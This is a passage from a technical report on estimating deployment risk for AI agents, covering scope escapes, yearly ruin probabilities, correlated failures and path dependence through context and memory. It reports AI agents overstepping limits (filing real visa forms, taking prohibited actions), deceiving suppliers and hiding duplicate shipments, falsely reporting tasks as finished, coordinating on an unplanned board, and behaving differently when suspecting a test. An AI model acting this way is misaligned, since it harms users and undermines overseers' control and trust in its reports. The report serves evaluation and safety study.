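A scope escape requires both that the agent attempts something forbidden and that the environment lets it happen. Bouke writes the hazard as

e = a × b,

where *a* is the chance of an out-of-scope attempt and *b* is the chance that such an attempt has an effect. In one study that Bouke cites, a model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs but carried them out in only 41%. In another, 23 of 25 runs contained a prohibited attempt and 3 succeeded. If the evaluator records only successes, an agent that never tries looks the same as one that tries constantly in a well-protected environment.

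Suppose the database agent attempted a forbidden deletion in 30 of its 10,000 episodes, and the test system's permissions blocked 27 of those attempts. Then *a* is 0.3% per task and *b* is 10%. If the company gives the agent broader permissions that block no deletions, deletions could be ten times as frequent as in the test, and one would be more likely than not within five working days. Narrower permissions could reduce the risk by as large a factor.

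This calculation assumes that the agent would make the same attempts under different permissions. Bouke warns against treating *a* as a fixed property of the agent, because the agent's attempts depend on which tools it has and on what happened to its earlier attempts. After being refused once, an agent might give up or try something else.

An escape is also not necessarily an absorbing failure. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic was testing on a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model submitted the form on the real website instead, filing 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August, none of which were processed. The model had clearly gone outside its task, but it caused no lasting harm. Conversely, an agent could destroy data while staying within its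 permissions if a manager approved a deletion by mistake. The evaluator should record whether an action was allowed separately from whether anyone could undo it.

### What evaluations and incident reports leave out

Bouke checked whether published evidence contains enough detail to estimate these quantities. The audit covers evaluations and incidents from January 2025 to September 2026.

| What the 102 evaluations recorded | Number |
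|---|---|
| An out-of-scope effect or a violation of the task's specification | 87 |
| Safe stopping as an outcome in its own right | 26 |
| Both of these as full outcomes | 20 |
| Blocked attempts separately from successful ones, at least in part | 23 |
| No distinction between an exhausted budget and failure | 79 |
| No statement of whether the agent knew its budget | 90 |
| Everything the model needs | 0 |

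The evaluation that came closest released 840 trajectories, with blocked attempts and exhausted budgets marked, but had no category for safe stopping. An agent that knows its budget may behave differently as the limit approaches. If so, a rate measured with a limit of 20 would not be valid for a limit of 100.

The 22 incidents suggest why stopping should be a separate category. In 13 of them, the agent carried on instead of stopping or asking for help, and 5 reports contain nothing about stopping. In one case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, but the command failed because of a configuration error, and the model tried to give up seven more times. If only the final outcome were recorded, this run would look like one in which the agent never tried to stop.

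At least six of the incidents involved tasks that the agent could not complete within its permissions. Bouke quantifies this connection using OpenAI's report on an evaluation in which agents set up a message board that nobody had planned for. No model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks (22%), but those tasks made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the same two percentages. A never-solved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as one that some model had solved ((0.93/198) ÷ (0.07/700)).

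Agents working on unsolved tasks presumably kept going for longer and had more opportunities to turn to the board, so they weren't necessarily 47 times as likely to do so at any given moment. In the invented database example, longer exposure alone raised the risk fivefold. OpenAI's published figures don't include the number of attempts the agents made, so we can't separate the effect of longer exposure from that of a greater tendency to coordinate. A task that no model has solved may also be very hard rather than impossible. Even so, a test with only solvable tasks could badly underestimate the risk for a company whose queue includes requests that the agent can't fulfil.

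The audit has weaknesses. Bouke designed both the model and the questions, and a single auditor made the first reading of every source. A second reader independently coded all 22 incidents and agreed with the first on safe stopping in 77% of cases, but on whether the task was feasible in only 55%. For a sample of 30 evaluations, the two readers agreed on the unit of an attempt only half the time. A third pass rechecked 50 evaluations, and the other 52 rest on one reading. The main conclusion doesn't depend on these judgements, because no evaluation meets every condition even if each doubtful answer counts in its favour.

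The incident counts are weaker evidence about risk. They come from public reports, which developers usually write after something has gone wrong. The reports therefore omit most attempts that the environment blocked and all runs in which nothing happened. Only one of the 22 incidents, the deletion of a production database, happened in deployment. An evaluator can use the reports to decide which endings to look for, but not to estimate how often they will occur.

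### What the test log should contain

Bouke proposes a log with one row for each attempt. From these rows, an evaluator can calculate the cumulative incidence of each ending without assuming constant hazards. For escapes, the evaluator divides the number of escapes at each attempt number by the number of runs still going, weights the result by the share of runs expected to last that long, and adds it to the running total. The weighting matters when runs have different limits; if every run has the same limit, the total is the proportion of runs that have escaped so far.

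The table shows the final log row for two invented episodes of the database agent. The first eleven fields are slightly condensed from Bouke's list. The last three record the starting conditions, whether a failure was absorbing, and how much work the agent had already done. The company will need these three fields when it applies the results to a year of continuous operation.

| Field | Episode with a deletion | Episode that reached its limit |
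|---|---|---|
| Episode, task, model and agent version | Episode 2,114, merging duplicate records, version 1.3 | Episode 7,390, importing an order file, version 1.3 |
| Can the agent complete the task within its permissions? | Yes | No, the order file is missing |
| Unit of an attempt | One command | One command |
| Attempt limit, and whether the agent knows it | 20, does not know | 20, does not know |
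| Attempt number | 4 | 20 |
| Event at this attempt | Out-of-scope effect | Run continued |
| Out-of-scope attempt, and whether it had an effect | Yes, it deleted a table | None here, but row 12 has a blocked deletion |
| Attempt to stop, and whether the system obeyed | None | None here, but row 15 has a failed request for help |
| Monitor's action | Observed only | Observed only |
| Detection and recovery after the effect | Found after 6 minutes, restore failed | Not applicable |
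| Ended or censored, with a link to the full record | Ended, link to transcript | Censored, link to transcript |
| State at the start | Fresh copy of database, no earlier notes | Fresh copy of database, no earlier notes |
| Failure group | Absorbing | None |
| Tasks completed since the last reset | 0 | 0 |

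## Calculating the risk of a whole deployment from a failure rate

The database agent made irreversible deletions in 0.03% of its test tasks. If every task at every company carries that risk, the risk for the year can be calculated in one line. Checking that assumption is most of the work, because two groups of customers with the same average rate can have yearly risks as different as 98% and 10%.

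### From one task to a year

To finish *n* tasks without a deletion, the agent has to get through the first task, then the second given that it got through the first, and so on. If *hₜ* is the hazard at task *t*, the agent passes that task with probability 1 − *hₜ*. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance of surviving, and the ruin probability is the remainder:

R(n) = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ).

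This follows from the definition of conditional probability and doesn't require the tasks to be independent. Any effect of earlier tasks on later ones is already in the hazards. The strong assumption comes when the evaluator fills in the numbers. If every hazard has the same value *p*, the formula becomes

R(n) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

This calculation gave the database agent's yearly risk of about 98% (more precisely, 97.6%). When *p* is small, the result is very close to 1 − e^(−np), so it depends mainly on *np*, the expected number of failures, which is 3.75 here.

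The test produced only 3 failures, so the failure rate is uncertain. A standard way to express this uncertainty is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is valid for any sample size if the test runs are independent and come from the same distribution. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) uses it to put lower limits on the reliability of agent systems. Here, the 95% interval runs from 0.0062% to 0.088%. If the true rate were 0.0062%, only 2.5% of tests this size would produce 3 or more failures, and if it were 0.088%, only 2.5% would produce 3 or fewer.

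| Horizon | Risk at 0.0062% | Risk at 0.03% | Risk at 0.088% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day (50 tasks) | 0.3% | 1.5% | 4.3% |
| 5 days (250 tasks) | 1.5% | 7.2% | 20% |
| 50 days (2,500 tasks) | 14% | 53% | 89% |
| 250 days (12,500 tasks) | 54% | 97.6% | over 99.99% |

For a full year, sampling error hardly affects the decision, because a deletion is more likely than not even at the low end of the interval. It matters much more for a trial week, where the risk could be as low as 1.5% or as high as 20%. The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for differences between the test and the deployment.

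### Why every claim needs a horizon

An agent with no planned end date may survive forever if its hazard falls toward zero fast enough. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) shows that a civilisation exposed to catastrophic risks has a positive probability of permanent survival only if its hazards add up to a finite number over all future time. The same condition applies to the failure probabilities of separate tasks, as long as no single task is certain to cause a failure.

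In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, the hazard at time *t* is (1 + t)^(k−2). If *k* is 0.5, the total hazard over all time is 2, and the chance of surviving forever is e⁻², or about 14%. If *k* is 1.5, the hazard still falls toward zero, but the total is infinite, so catastrophe is certain.

However, this is a poor guide to the risk in any particular year. Suppose one database agent has a hazard of 0.03% divided by the task number. Its hazards add up to infinity, so it will eventually delete something, but its risk over the first 12,500 tasks is only 0.3%. It would need roughly 10^1,003 tasks to reach a 50% chance of deleting something. Suppose another agent has a hazard of 0.03% per task throughout the first year and zero afterwards. It has a 2.4% chance of never deleting anything, but the company would be wrong to prefer it, because it has a 97.6% chance of deleting something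 in the first year.

### When some deployments are riskier than others

The risk can also differ between customers, as in the earlier example where only half gave the agent live data. Suppose instead that an unusual database layout at one company in ten gives the agent a deletion rate of 0.3% per task, and that the rate at the other nine is zero. A test that samples all ten layouts equally would still measure a deletion rate of 0.03% on average. Over the year, only the companies with the unusual layout would lose data, and each of them is almost certain to, so about 10% of companies would suffer a deletion rather than 97.6%.

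If work continued after each loss, the expected number of deletions per company would still be 3.75. But a company with the unusual layout would average 37.5 deletions, and only the first would add to the number of companies that have lost their data.

| Deletion rate per task | Expected deletions at an affected company | Companies with a deletion in the year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% at every company | 3.75 | 97.6% |
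| 0.06% at one company in two | 7.5 | 50% |
| 0.3% at one company in ten | 37.5 | 10% |
| 3% at one company in a hundred | 375 | 1% |

The mathematical reason is Jensen's inequality. Plotted against *p*, the survival probability (1 − p)ⁿ is a curve that bends upward. For any such curve, the average of its values at several points is at least as high as its value at the average point. Here the average survival is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.997^12,500, or about 90%, while survival at the average rate is about 2%. Putting the average rate into the formula therefore gives too high a risk whenever deployments differ, and the correct risk is

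R(n) = 1 − ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ f(p) dp,

where *f* describes how the rates are spread across deployments.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this effect in data on jailbreaking, which means getting a model to comply with harmful requests. They tried each of 159 prompts many times. For any single prompt, the chance that *k* attempts all failed shrank exponentially with *k*, as the simple formula predicts. The average of this chance over all prompts usually shrank far more slowly, roughly as a power of *k*, because a few prompts had tiny success rates and kept failing for many attempts. For example, if success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, all ten attempts fail for 9% of prompts, compared with 0.1% if every prompt has the average success rate of 50%. Llama 3 8B was an exception, as every prompt eventually worked on it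 and the average fell faster than any power of *k*.

A mixed group also seems to become safer with time even if none of its members changes. *A comparison of the beta‐geometric model with landmarking for dynamic prediction* (van Eekelen, Putter and colleagues, 2019) describes this among couples trying to conceive. The most fertile couples conceive early and leave the group, so a model that ignores the passage of time overestimates the chances of those who remain. In the paper's main simulation, the average chance per cycle among couples still trying falls to about a third of its starting value after 13 unsuccessful cycles. The paper also describes a version of the model in which some couples have no chance of conceiving, like the nine in ten companies that are safe.

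After 1,000 tasks without a deletion, the chance that a database company has the dangerous layout falls from 10% to about 0.5%. The average hazard among companies that have not had a deletion falls by a factor of 18 in 20 working days, although no agent has learned anything. In AI progress data, agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, and some analysts inferred from the shape of this decline that an agent's hazard falls as it works through a task. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the same effect can produce a curve of this shape when the hazard is constant within each task but differs between tasks.

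Success rates on ordinary tasks seem to vary a great deal from task to task. Zhao cites an analysis of repeated runs by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In 83% of cases, an agent's runs at a task either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) examined 16 models on 99 coding problems, with five runs of each. Most success rates were close to 0 or 1, and for a typical model about three quarters of the variation was between problems rather than between runs of the same problem. These results concern task success, not rare deletions at customers, so the evaluator can't take the spread of deletion rates from them, but they are a reason to doubt a single common rate as the default assumption.

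Suppose the 10,000 test episodes covered ten database layouts, with 1,000 episodes each. If every layout had the same risk, all 3 deletions would fall on one layout only 1% of the time, so finding that pattern in the test log would be fairly strong evidence for the 10% figure over the 97.6% one.

Ignoring heterogeneity can also make an estimate too optimistic. *Estimating the number of usability problems affecting medical devices* applies the same inequality to testing, where using one average detection rate makes a test look more complete than it is. Suppose an agent has two faults, which show up in 10% and 0.1% of episodes. If both appeared at the average rate of about 5%, 50 episodes would reveal each fault with 92% probability. At their actual rates, the first fault is almost certain to appear, and the second has a 5% chance.

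Heterogeneity also raises the risk of harms that need several things to go wrong in succession. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example in which a hidden factor determines at the start of a campaign whether all its attempts succeed. If the factor is favourable in 1% of campaigns, each attempt on its own has a 1% chance of success. Two successes in a row also have a 1% chance, a hundred times the 0.01% expected if the attempts were independent. A limit on the average rate would not protect against this, so their guarantee requires the limit to hold after every possible history.

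### Variation within one run

Risk also varies between tasks within a company. Suppose that at every company, one task in ten carries a 0.3% risk and the others carry none. The average is again 0.03%, and each company does 1,250 dangerous tasks during the year. Its risk for the year is 1 − 0.997^1,250, or 97.66%, slightly higher than the 97.65% when every task carries the same 0.03% risk.

*Modeling the relative risk of SARS-CoV-2 infection* contains a general proof, written for a visit to a stadium that consists of segments such as sitting, eating and using the bathroom. If *s* is the sum of the risks in all the segments, the chance *R* of infection at some point satisfies

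1 − e⁻ˢ ≤ R ≤ s.

The left side follows from the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, which implies that the product of numbers with a fixed average is largest when they are all equal. The probability of no failure is a product, so uneven hazards can only lower it. The right side holds because adding the risks counts cases with multiple failures more than once. For a total of 0.15, which is ten days' work for the database agent, the limits are 13.9% and 15%, so the sum is a good enough estimate however the risk is distributed across tasks.

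The proof assumes that the segments are statistically independent, which the paper lists among its most problematic assumptions. A database layout that makes every task dangerous violates this assumption. The evaluator therefore needs to know whether the year's total hazard differs between companies. If dangerous tasks arrive at random, each company gets about 1,250 of them, give or take 34, so the totals are nearly equal. If some companies receive only dangerous tasks and others receive none, the totals are as unequal as in the layout example.

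### Damage that builds up

The calculation so far assumes that a single bad step ends the run. Some deployments instead end when small losses use up a reserve, such as cash, spare storage or the number of faulty records that customers will tolerate. Wang and colleagues mention a simulated vending business in which every model tested had runs that derailed after the model misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in loops. Forgotten orders can together bankrupt such a business even if no single one would.

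The simplest model is the *gambler's ruin* problem. At each step the agent gains one unit with probability *p* or loses one with probability *q* = 1 − *p*, and it is ruined when its reserve reaches zero. Let *r* be the chance that it ever falls one unit below its present level. Either the next step is a loss, or it is a gain and the agent then has to fall two units, so

r = q + pr².

The solutions are 1 and *q*/*p*. If losses are at least as likely as gains, *r* is 1 and ruin is certain. If gains are more likely, *r* is *q*/*p*. An agent that starts with *k* units is ruined only if it falls by one unit *k* times, so in this case its probability of eventual ruin is (*q*/*p*)ᵏ.

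Suppose an agent runs a small shop, and each day it has a 52% chance of gaining one unit and a 48% chance of losing one. It gains 0.04 units a day on average, regardless of how many it has in reserve.

| Starting reserve | Ruin within 250 days | Eventual ruin | Mean time to ruin if the owner withdraws any surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 45% | 149 days |
| 20 | 8% | 20% | 786 days |
| 50 | 0.02% | 1.8% | about 16,200 days |

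Successful runs add to the agent's reserve, which lowers the hazard fast enough that the agent can survive forever. If the owner withdraws everything above the starting amount, the reserve can't grow and ruin becomes certain. The same problem arises with a disk of fixed size, because free space can't exceed the disk's capacity.

A test that resets every day would measure the average gain of 0.04 units correctly but provide almost no information about the risk of ruin. Even nine-day episodes that each start with 10 units could never end in ruin. The chance of ruin is also very sensitive to the odds, and a test of 10,000 steps measures the 52% only to within about one percentage point. With a reserve of 50 units, the chance of eventual ruin is 14% if the true figure is 51%, and 0.2% if it is 53%.

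In the model, every step is independent and has the same size. In a real business, a misread delivery schedule could cause a week of losses, and clustered losses like these usually make ruin more likely for the same average gain. The formula is therefore better for showing the value of a reserve than for giving a final figure for a real business's risk of ruin.

### Many copies of one agent

A developer usually has many customers and may want to know the chance that any of them suffers a failure. Suppose an improved database agent has a yearly ruin probability *F* of 1% at each of 100 companies. If the companies' fates are independent, the chance of at least one failure among *N* companies is

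1 − (1 − F)ᴺ,

which is 63%. Bouke points out that agents can fail together without communicating, because they may share a model or an environment, or face equally difficult tasks. Without independence, the chance of at least one failure can be anywhere between *F* and the smaller of 1 and *NF*. Here that means anywhere from 1% to 100%.

| How failures at the 100 companies are related | Expected failures | At least one | Ten or more |
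|---|---|---|---|
| A shared flaw affects all or none | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| Half the risk is shared, half independent | 1 | 40% | 0.5% |
| Independent | 1 | 63% | less than 1 in 10 million |
| Exactly one company fails each year | 1 | 100% | 0% |

The expected number of failures is the same in every row because expected values add up whether or not the events are related. But if the companies share a flaw, such as a faulty model update that reaches every customer on the same day, most years pass with no failures and in a rare bad year all 100 companies need help at once. An insurer that planned for one claim a year could go bankrupt after the first bad year, even though its estimate of the average was right.

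There is good evidence that agents based on the same model share failures. Bhardwaj and colleagues gave 18,000 tasks to pairs of agents in which one handed its work to the other. When both agents used the same model, both failed in 90% of the cases where at least one did. Using a different model for the second agent significantly reduced the association between their failures, but also changing the vendor made no significant further difference. Because the second agent worked from the first one's output, this setup is closer to a production line than to separate companies, so the 90% figure does not apply directly to a forecast for 100 customers.

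Diverse systems don't necessarily fail independently either. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) compared 48 versions of a program, written using various combinations of model, agent software and programming language. On 429 of a million inputs, at least two versions failed, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

Shared failures lower the risk for a chain in which every agent must succeed, because they leave more runs with no failure, but they raise the risk when one agent is supposed to catch another's mistakes. Suppose an agent and its reviewer each miss a dangerous deletion 1% of the time. If they fail independently, both miss it 0.01% of the time. If their failures overlap as much as in the 90% result, both miss it about 0.95% of the time, so the reviewer adds almost no protection. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured agents that failed often, so the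 overlap for rare failures could be quite different.

Copies of the same agent also share any error in the estimate of its failure rate. For the original database agent, the test is compatible with yearly risks from 54% to nearly 100%. If all customers have the same rate, adding more of them doesn't reduce this uncertainty. Out of a thousand customers, anywhere from about 540 to almost all could lose data in a year.

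## Testing whether earlier events change later behaviour

A reset test measures the hazard at the start of a run. That is enough if the hazard never changes, but an agent may be path-dependent, meaning that earlier events in the run change the chance of later failure. A cluster of failures doesn't prove path dependence. If the database agent makes ten mistakes in a row at one company, the first may have led to the others, or the company's data may be confusing. To tell these explanations apart, the evaluator has to keep the next task the same and change only the history before it.

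There are several ways an earlier event can affect a model's behaviour on a later task. The most direct is through the context, which is the text the model receives as input when it acts.

| Channel | Example for the database agent | What would undo it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own errors in its context | It merged two records wrongly this morning and repeats the method | Starting a new session |
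| Wrong entries in memory | A note describes a live table as a disposable copy | Finding and deleting the note |
| Constraints lost in a summary | A summary of last week's work omits an order to leave the billing table alone | Restoring the original order |
| Learning during deployment | Feedback from staff changes the model's weights (its internal parameters) | Going back to an earlier version of the model |
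| Reactions of people and other agents | After a quiet month, staff approve its requests without reading them | Changing how the staff work |

### A fault that reset tests cannot reveal

Suppose the database agent never makes an irreversible deletion when its memory is empty, but each task has a 0.05% chance of leaving a bad note in memory, such as the one about the live table. Once such a note is there, the agent makes an irreversible deletion in 0.1% of later tasks. The developer could run 10 million one-task episodes, each starting with an empty memory, and see no irreversible deletions.

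Let *c* be the chance that a task leaves the bad note, and *d* the chance of a deletion at each task after that. The agent can survive *n* tasks in two ways. It may never write the note, which has probability (1 − c)ⁿ, or it may write the note at some task *t* and then get through the remaining *n* − *t* tasks. Adding up these possibilities gives a ruin probability of

R(n) = 1 − [d(1 − c)ⁿ − c(1 − d)ⁿ] / (d − c).

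With *c* = 0.0005, *d* = 0.001 and 12,500 tasks, the result is about 99.6%. On average, the agent writes the note after 40 working days and makes its first deletion 20 working days later.

| Horizon | Chance that the agent has written the note | Chance of a deletion | Chance with a constant hazard of 0.03% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2.5% | 0.06% | 1.5% |
| 5 days | 12% | 1.4% | 7.2% |
| 20 days | 39% | 15% | 26% |
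| 50 days | 71% | 51% | 53% |
| 250 days | 99.8% | 99.6% | 97.6% |

This agent would look much safer than the original constant-hazard agent during a trial week, but it is slightly more likely to cause a deletion by the end of the year.

The developer could have found the problem without running more tasks, by grouping the 10,000 test tasks into sessions and carrying memory over within each session. The chance of seeing at least one deletion would be 11% with 200 sessions of 50 tasks, and 81% with 10 sessions of 1,000. Even in the one-task episodes, about five of the 10,000 would end with the bad note in memory, and an evaluator who read the memory before each reset would probably find one.

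Clearing the agent's memory every night would reduce the yearly risk from 99.6% to about 14%, but a nightly restart made no difference for the agent with a constant hazard. The right precaution therefore depends on whether the agent is path-dependent, and through which channel. Clearing the memory may also make an agent less efficient, since Froger and colleagues found that agents can work more efficiently by reusing what they learned earlier.

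### Errors in the agent's own context

The clearest experiment on whether earlier events change later behaviour is in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025). Each language model had a dictionary that assigned a number from −99 to 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The score for a turn depended only on whether the model updated its previous total correctly, so one early mistake didn't automatically make every later turn count as a failure.

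When told to answer without reasoning first, all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. A model that stayed 99% accurate on each turn would have an even chance of completing about 69 turns without a mistake. The best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, fell below an even chance within 15 turns.

Accuracy on individual turns declined as the conversation went on, either because the context was getting longer or because it contained more mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones at a chosen error rate, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even after an error-free history, so length alone reduces accuracy to some extent. But accuracy fell further as the history contained more errors, an effect Sinha and colleagues call *self-conditioning*. Very large models such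 as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect after 100 error-free turns, but their accuracy also fell as the error rate in the history rose.

Gemma3 12B stayed accurate for more turns when it could see only the most recent ones, and a smaller window helped more. This works for the running total because the model needs only the latest total and the next word. The database agent needs more of its history, and a window short enough to exclude last week's mistakes would also exclude the instructions it received then.

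Telling models to recheck their earlier work was less reliable. It helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the checking used up their context sooner, and their accuracy then dropped sharply. Qwen3 models that reason before answering gained very little and sometimes made new arithmetic errors during the check.

Those reasoning models didn't need the help because they showed no self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have taught the models to aim for a correct answer instead of continuing the pattern in front of them, or that the software may help by removing their earlier reasoning from the context. An evaluator therefore shouldn't assume either that a current reasoning agent has this weakness or that it is immune outside arithmetic.

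The evidence from realistic tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that roughly 20% of those in GAIA, 33% in WebShop and 48% in ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning, for example because the agent kept repeating a mistake. They admit that it is hard to say objectively which steps are correct. They also didn't rerun the tasks with the first mistake removed, so some of those agents might have failed anyway.

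### Derailment and recovery in a simulated business

Longer simulations show what can happen after a misunderstanding. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave each agent $500 and a simulated vending machine with a daily fee of $2. The agent had to find suppliers, order goods, restock the machine and set prices, for up to 2,000 messages. Each model had five runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with the highest mean net worth, $2,218, compared with $844 for a person who tried the task once. But its worst run ended with $476 and no sales.

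Many of the bad runs started when a supplier's email gave a delivery date and the agent assumed, on the morning of that date, that the goods had already arrived. It sent a helper to restock the machine, and the helper reported an error because the goods were still on their way. The agent only needed to wait until later in the day. In one run, Claude declared the business closed, found that the daily fee was still leaving its account, and tried to report this to the FBI as a financial crime. In another, o3-mini began describing its tool calls in words instead of making them, and continued for about 1,300 messages.

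Not every derailment was permanent. A Gemini 2.0 Flash agent announced that its business had failed, but more than 800 messages later it noticed the date on an old email, worked out that the goods had arrived after it tried to restock, and started selling again. A derailed run therefore shouldn't automatically count as an absorbing failure in a risk estimate.

Backlund and Petersson argue that a full context does not explain why agents stopped selling. Across nine models, the correlation between the day sales stopped and the day the agent's context filled up was only 0.167. That figure depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro, and leaving it out raises the correlation to 0.81. A better argument is that Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its context was full. In a separate comparison, GPT-4o mini did worse with a longer context, which fits the benefit of a short window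 in the running-total experiment. However, each setting had only five runs, and their results varied widely. Nobody restarted a run from the morning of the delivery with the misunderstanding corrected, so the benchmark can't show how much of the later trouble the misunderstanding caused.

The successors to these models do far better on the benchmark's second version. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes a simulated year in which suppliers may cheat or go out of business and customers may demand refunds. The best models use their tools at a steady rate throughout the year, with "no signs of performance degradation". GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515 over five runs. In September 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* reported six-run averages of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. Some of the progress may come from the new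 version's better tools for notes and reminders. Models still have room to improve, as Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000.

This is good evidence that agents can now run for long periods without collapsing. But a bank balance measures profit, and an agent can stay profitable while following a bad rule. In the September runs, all three models deceived suppliers, and Andon Labs reports that Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. An agent that keeps such a policy in its notes could apply it to every later delivery while staying coherent.

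A simulation's events can also make an agent suspect that it is being tested. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report on an Andon Labs post, describes how Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth in November. The model remembered details from the benchmark's paper, thought a supplier's bankruptcy was a set-up and a customer's complaint was a test question, and placed only small orders. These events did change its later behaviour, but perhaps not as they would in a real business.

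### Memory, summaries and learning

A wrong entry in memory can last much longer than an error in the context, because a new session doesn't remove it. For example, an agent in Froger and colleagues' experiment kept reusing the script with a fixed limit. An entry can also be correct when the agent writes it and become wrong later. *Neither Layer Alone* (Shen, 2026) describes an agent with a note to email a vendor after confirming approval. In one history the approval is still valid, and in another somebody withdrew it after the last session. If the notes leave out the date and source of the approval, the two histories look the same to an agent that relies on its notes alone. Shen concludes that the agent must act identically in both and will therefore be wrong in one of them. But an agent that always asked for approval again would be safe in both, though it would have to ask an extra question.

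Summaries create the same problem. When a long run no longer fits in the context, the agent's software usually replaces older text with a summary, which may omit a constraint that seemed unimportant at the time. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenClaw, an open-source agent system, prompts the agent to save important information before this happens. The agent still has to recognise what will matter later. For the database agent, an evaluator could give the order about the billing table on the first day, let the software summarise the context several times, and then assign a task that would be easiest to complete by changing that table.

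Shen proposes several measurements for agents that keep state between sessions, including the share of an agent's active beliefs that have become false, whether it can identify after an interruption which actions it has already taken, and whether it detects that a goal has expired. The paper is an argument without experiments, so it gives no failure rates. Shen also points out that after an update, the new model may interpret the same notes differently, so a memory that was harmless with one version could be dangerous with the next.

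Some future systems may also change their weights during deployment. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (January 2026) distinguishes this from memory, because an operator can delete a harmful document but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. In its hypothetical example, a coding assistant learns from satisfied users. People who object to a refusal often turn out to have a legitimate reason, so the assistant gradually refuses less. Repeated testing may not solve this, because the assistant could also learn from the tests. According to the article, frontier models were not yet learning this way at scale at the time. If an agent's weights are fixed, an evaluator can copy everything it has learned by copying its files.

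Safeguards might also weaken within a single long conversation, without a change to the model's weights. Sinha and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger models shifted more in personality over many turns, but neither that work nor a running total measures whether a model still refuses harmful requests. The evaluator can test this by making the same prohibited request at the start of a conversation, after several hundred ordinary turns, and after the same number of turns in which the user repeatedly objected to refusals. If the model complies only in the last case, the user's pressure is a more likely cause than the conversation's length.

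### Reactions of users and other agents

An agent's surroundings can change even if the agent doesn't. In Bouke's terms, if staff stop reading the database agent's requests, an out-of-scope attempt is more likely to have an effect. The agent may make such attempts no more often than before, and a copy of it in a test environment would show no change.

Agents can also pick up unsafe practices from other agents. Shapira and colleagues observed this when they let twenty researchers interact for two weeks with agents that had persistent memories and could rewrite their own instruction files. Some agents also reported that they had finished tasks when they had not. The researchers were looking for weaknesses, often by trying to manipulate the agents, and they also report attempts that failed. The study therefore shows that these problems can occur, but it doesn't measure how often.

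In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) tried to compare populations of agents in five simulated towns with the same rules, places and roles. The only planned difference between the towns was the model behind the agents. Each town ran for 15 days with ten agents that kept memories, formed relationships and voted on laws. An agent could die if it ran out of energy or if the others voted to remove it.

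| Town | Agents alive at the end | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | No recorded violence, theft or arson |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | Crimes accumulated throughout |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | Many crimes, and everyone dead within four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | Few crimes, but almost no cooperation |
| A mixture of all four | 3 of 10 | Crimes rose quickly, then levelled off |

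The town that mixed agents from different models is the most relevant to path dependence. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions when they lived only with each other, but in 0.4% when they lived among other models. The rate for Gemini agents fell from 5.3% to 4.2%. Claude agents committed no violations when they lived only with each other, and three in 8,168 actions in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues infer that an agent's behaviour depends partly on the other agents around it.

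The ten agents in a town influence each other, so they don't count as ten independent trials, and a single run of each town couldn't separate the effect of the model from chance. The researchers ran each configuration several times and say that the general outcome was consistent. But they don't say how many times, and every published figure comes from a single run that they chose as representative. The contrast between, for example, the Claude and Grok towns is therefore fairly credible, but much of the drop from 4.6% to 0.4% could be due to chance.

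There are other reasons to doubt that drop. The mixed town had only three Grok agents, and one of them committed nine of their ten violations. Among the same town's three Gemini agents, the rate ranged from 0.6% to 7.8%, so agents with the same model in the same town can differ by a factor of 13. The Grok town also ended within four days, so the comparison is partly between younger and older agents. Akkil and colleagues describe these observations as illustrations, not causal claims about the models.

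### Comparing fresh, aged and damaged states

An evaluator can adapt the running-total experiment to test a real agent by giving the agent the same next task after different histories and comparing the results. Three starting states are enough for the main comparisons.

| Starting state | What the agent carries | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh | Its instructions only | The baseline, as in the reset test |
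| Normally aged | Context, memory and files from 1,000 ordinary tasks | Against fresh: the overall effect of ordinary work |
| Deliberately damaged | The same aged state with one planted fault | Against aged: the effect of that fault |

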